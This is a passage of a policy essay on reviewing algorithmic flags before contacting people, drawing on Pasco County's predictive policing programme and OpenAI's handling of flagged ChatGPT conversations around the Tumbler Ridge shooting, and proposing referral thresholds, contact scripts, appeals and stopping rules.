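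The visits show why staff need to review a case before demanding a response. People generally have no duty to answer a deputy's questions, but a former corporal, who was also suing, said his team looked for violations such as long grass or faded house numbers when a family wouldn't talk. In one recorded visit, a deputy threatened to cite a 19-year-old for missing house numbers unless she let deputies search the house for her 15-year-old brother. Similarly, people who did not reply to Robodebt's written requests got a bill.

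Agencies sometimes need a deadline. A benefits office could hardly check eligibility if failing to reply had no consequences. But it can have someone read the file before setting the deadline, and treat silence as a reason to try another phone number or address, not as proof of ineligibility.

Deputies also kept acting on information they could have corrected. They went to one mother's home at least eight times looking for her teenage son, who was under court-ordered house arrest at his grandmother's home in another county. A body camera recorded the mother explaining this on the fifth visit, but deputies came back at least three more times. She said they also once handcuffed her husband because they mistook him for his brother. The sheriff's office said that incident was unrelated to the programme and that the deputy had apologised.

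One visit can be justified on the grounds that it may be the only way to find out that a record is wrong, but eight visits cannot. A service also has easier ways to check. In this case, another agency already had the answer because a court had ordered where the boy should live.

The main help the office offered was a small card with contact details for 20 local organisations. Deputies could not arrange any help themselves, whereas a clinician who calls a veteran on the REACH VET list can arrange an appointment. One boy's state file recorded repeated self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the office had access to a portion that labelled him at risk. The office said that the programme used only crime data and that it had given him the card. He died by suicide six weeks after a visit. Nobody can say what part the visits played, and the office rejected any blame, but a reviewer who read the file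 should have asked whether another police visit was the right response.

Two adults whose teenagers were on the list told the newspaper that they appreciated deputies stepping in. The sheriff's office pointed to a fall in burglaries and thefts after 2011, but property crime fell about as much in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison is too crude to rule out a small effect, but it gives little evidence that the program worked.

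The office also used information collected for other purposes. According to EFF, a separate system labelled schoolchildren as potential future criminals using their grades, absences and records of having been a victim of crime. One D grade in a semester, or three or four absences in a quarter, marked a student as "at risk", according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*. Such facts can help a school predict who will fail to graduate, as Wisconsin's system did, and sending a tutor to a struggling student is a sensible response to that prediction. But this does not show that the same facts predict crime well enough to justify sending an officer.

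A service that used school absence to predict crime would have to measure the precision again for that outcome, even if, as a sheriff could reasonably argue, students who miss school are arrested more often. If 2% of absent students would later commit a serious offence, against 1% of all students, absence would double the risk, but 98 of every 100 visits would go to families whose child would not have committed one. A wrong contact would also do more harm, because families mind an unneeded visit from a deputy more than an unneeded offer of tutoring.

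Four residents sued. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the residents' lawyers, the sheriff admitted in December 2024, just before the trial, that the checks had violated the Constitution's protections for family association, the home and due process, and agreed never to resume the programme. The sheriff's office agreed to pay the four a total of $105,000, the Florida journalist Perry reports.

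### Chatbots and the Tumbler Ridge attack

People also tell chatbots about suicide and violence, and the companies have to decide when to tell someone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts that may involve violence or other harm.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss it, ban the account or pass it on.
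3. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. The company notifies police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

OpenAI treats suicide differently. ChatGPT shows the user a helpline or suggests talking to someone they trust, with no person involved. In September 2025, OpenAI did not refer such cases to police, to protect users' privacy, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a message if the system and human reviewers both detect signs of acute distress. The message contains only what the parents need to keep the child safe, and they cannot read the conversations. In April 2026, the company announced a feature that would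 let adults name a trusted contact to notify.

This arrangement fits the test fairly well. Showing a user a helpline number does almost no harm if the flag is wrong, so software can do it at once. A message to a parent discloses something sensitive, and a call to the police can do serious harm, so a person reviews the flag first. That review protects people from a wrongful visit, but it also means that a stranger reads what they wrote. When OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025, many users were angry that it was scanning their conversations at all, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism.

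The most serious dispute over this process concerns a case in which nobody made contact. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided it did not meet the threshold for doing so, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). They banned the account, but the attacker opened a second one, which the company found only after the attack.

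By the terms of the test, the flag was right and the review dropped it. An invented example shows why having the system call the police by itself would not work. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning a serious attack. If the system catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags just one in 10,000 of the others, it produces about 50,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each real case. Police who received them all would need their own ranked review list to sort them by urgency. At half an hour per flag, about 50 full-time staff at the company could review everything in a quarter.

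Lowering the reviewers' threshold for referral is a much better response than removing the reviewers. They should refer a case if the chance that it is real exceeds *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of preventing an attack and *H* is the harm of a needless police visit. If *B* is 200 times *H*, the threshold is about 0.5%. A rule that requires evidence of a target, a weapon and a date will miss many cases above that threshold.

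OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The letter dates work on them to "several months ago", which suggests that some of it came before the attack. If so, the company might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister asked in March for this kind of check on every message flagged in the past year. Any service that loosens its threshold should recheck its recent dismissals, or at least a random sample of them.

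In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist gives the best argument against going further. He warns that low thresholds would expose users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely, and that the same duty could spread to email and text messages. He thinks in hindsight that reporting would have been better than a ban in this case, but that the company should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process. He wants companies to publish their standards and how many reports they make to police each year.

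Others want legal duties. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that Parliament has never set clear rules for what an AI company must do when its systems detect danger. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, argue for bringing chatbots under a planned law on online harms. These proposals are compatible with Geist's demand for transparency. The disagreement is over *H*. Someone who counts only the needless police visit will want a low threshold, but including the loss of privacy for hundreds of millions of users would raise it.

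The families' lawsuits raise the narrower question of who decided whether to call the police. Thirty new complaints in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says that political and public-relations concerns played no part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has decided who is right. British Columbia sued the company later that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

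OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. Readers therefore can't tell whether referrals rose or fell, and the total doesn't show how many involved real threats. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To be useful, the report would have to give the number of flags staff reviewed, the number they referred, and the number of those referrals that police thought were real threats.

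OpenAI is also adding steps that involve no outside contact. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give more guarded answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and the company is working on other automated ways to intervene earlier. With guarded answers, a wrongly flagged novelist or historian gets less detail, which is annoying but far less harmful than a visit from the police.

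### Controls before anyone makes contact

Without some structure, reviewers can end up passing every flag. The controls below take time, which raises *c*. In the first example, however, reviewed contact remains worthwhile until *c* reaches 1.4 points, nearly three times the assumed 0.5, so a service has room to take a fair amount of care.

One person should decide on each contact, and the file should record who it was. That person needs the authority to say no, and a manager who overrules them should have to sign for the decision. In the OpenAI dispute, the two sides disagree even about which team made the decision. Recording the name also helps the person contacted, who can ask to speak to someone who knows the case.

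**A contact script** should say who is calling, what they can offer and whether the person is free to refuse. Any message that someone else might see should leave out what was inferred about the person. A housing adviser could leave this voicemail: "I'm calling from the council's advice team about a free service. You don't have to call back, and nothing will change if you don't." After confirming who they are speaking to, the adviser can explain that the council uses records to find people who may be struggling with rent. Staff should be able to depart from the wording. REACH VET doesn't use a script, but its callers are clinicians, and many of them already know the patient.

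Before the contact, the reviewer should write down what they checked, what they found apart from the score, and what they expect the contact to achieve. Two or three sentences are enough. "High score" should not count as a reason for contact, since every case on the list has one. Afterwards, someone should record whether the flag was right. If reviewers also record the flags they dismiss, and a colleague re-examines a random sample of those, the service can estimate *p*, *s* and *f* instead of guessing them.

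**A way to object.** In University of Iowa's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), Aislinn Conrad, a former child protection worker, argues that families should understand why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the decision. Pasco County's manuals gave people no way to find out whether they were on the list, or to appeal. Police may have good reason not to tell a suspect about an investigation, but that reason hardly applies to people whom deputies have already visited a dozen times. An objection should pause further contact while someone who did not make the original decision reviews it, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

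**A rule for stopping.** A service should set a limit on contact in advance, for example three attempts to reach someone, and stop sooner if the person declines or the facts turn out to be wrong. In Pasco, a family friend asked deputies to ease up on a woman who had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest, and they replied that they would not stop monitoring her for a "couple of years". The programme needs a limit too. With the figures for a serious contact, even reviewed contact does more harm than good once fewer than about 11% of flags are right. A service can check its precision every month, suspend contact when precision falls below that level, and start again only after someone has found out why it fell.
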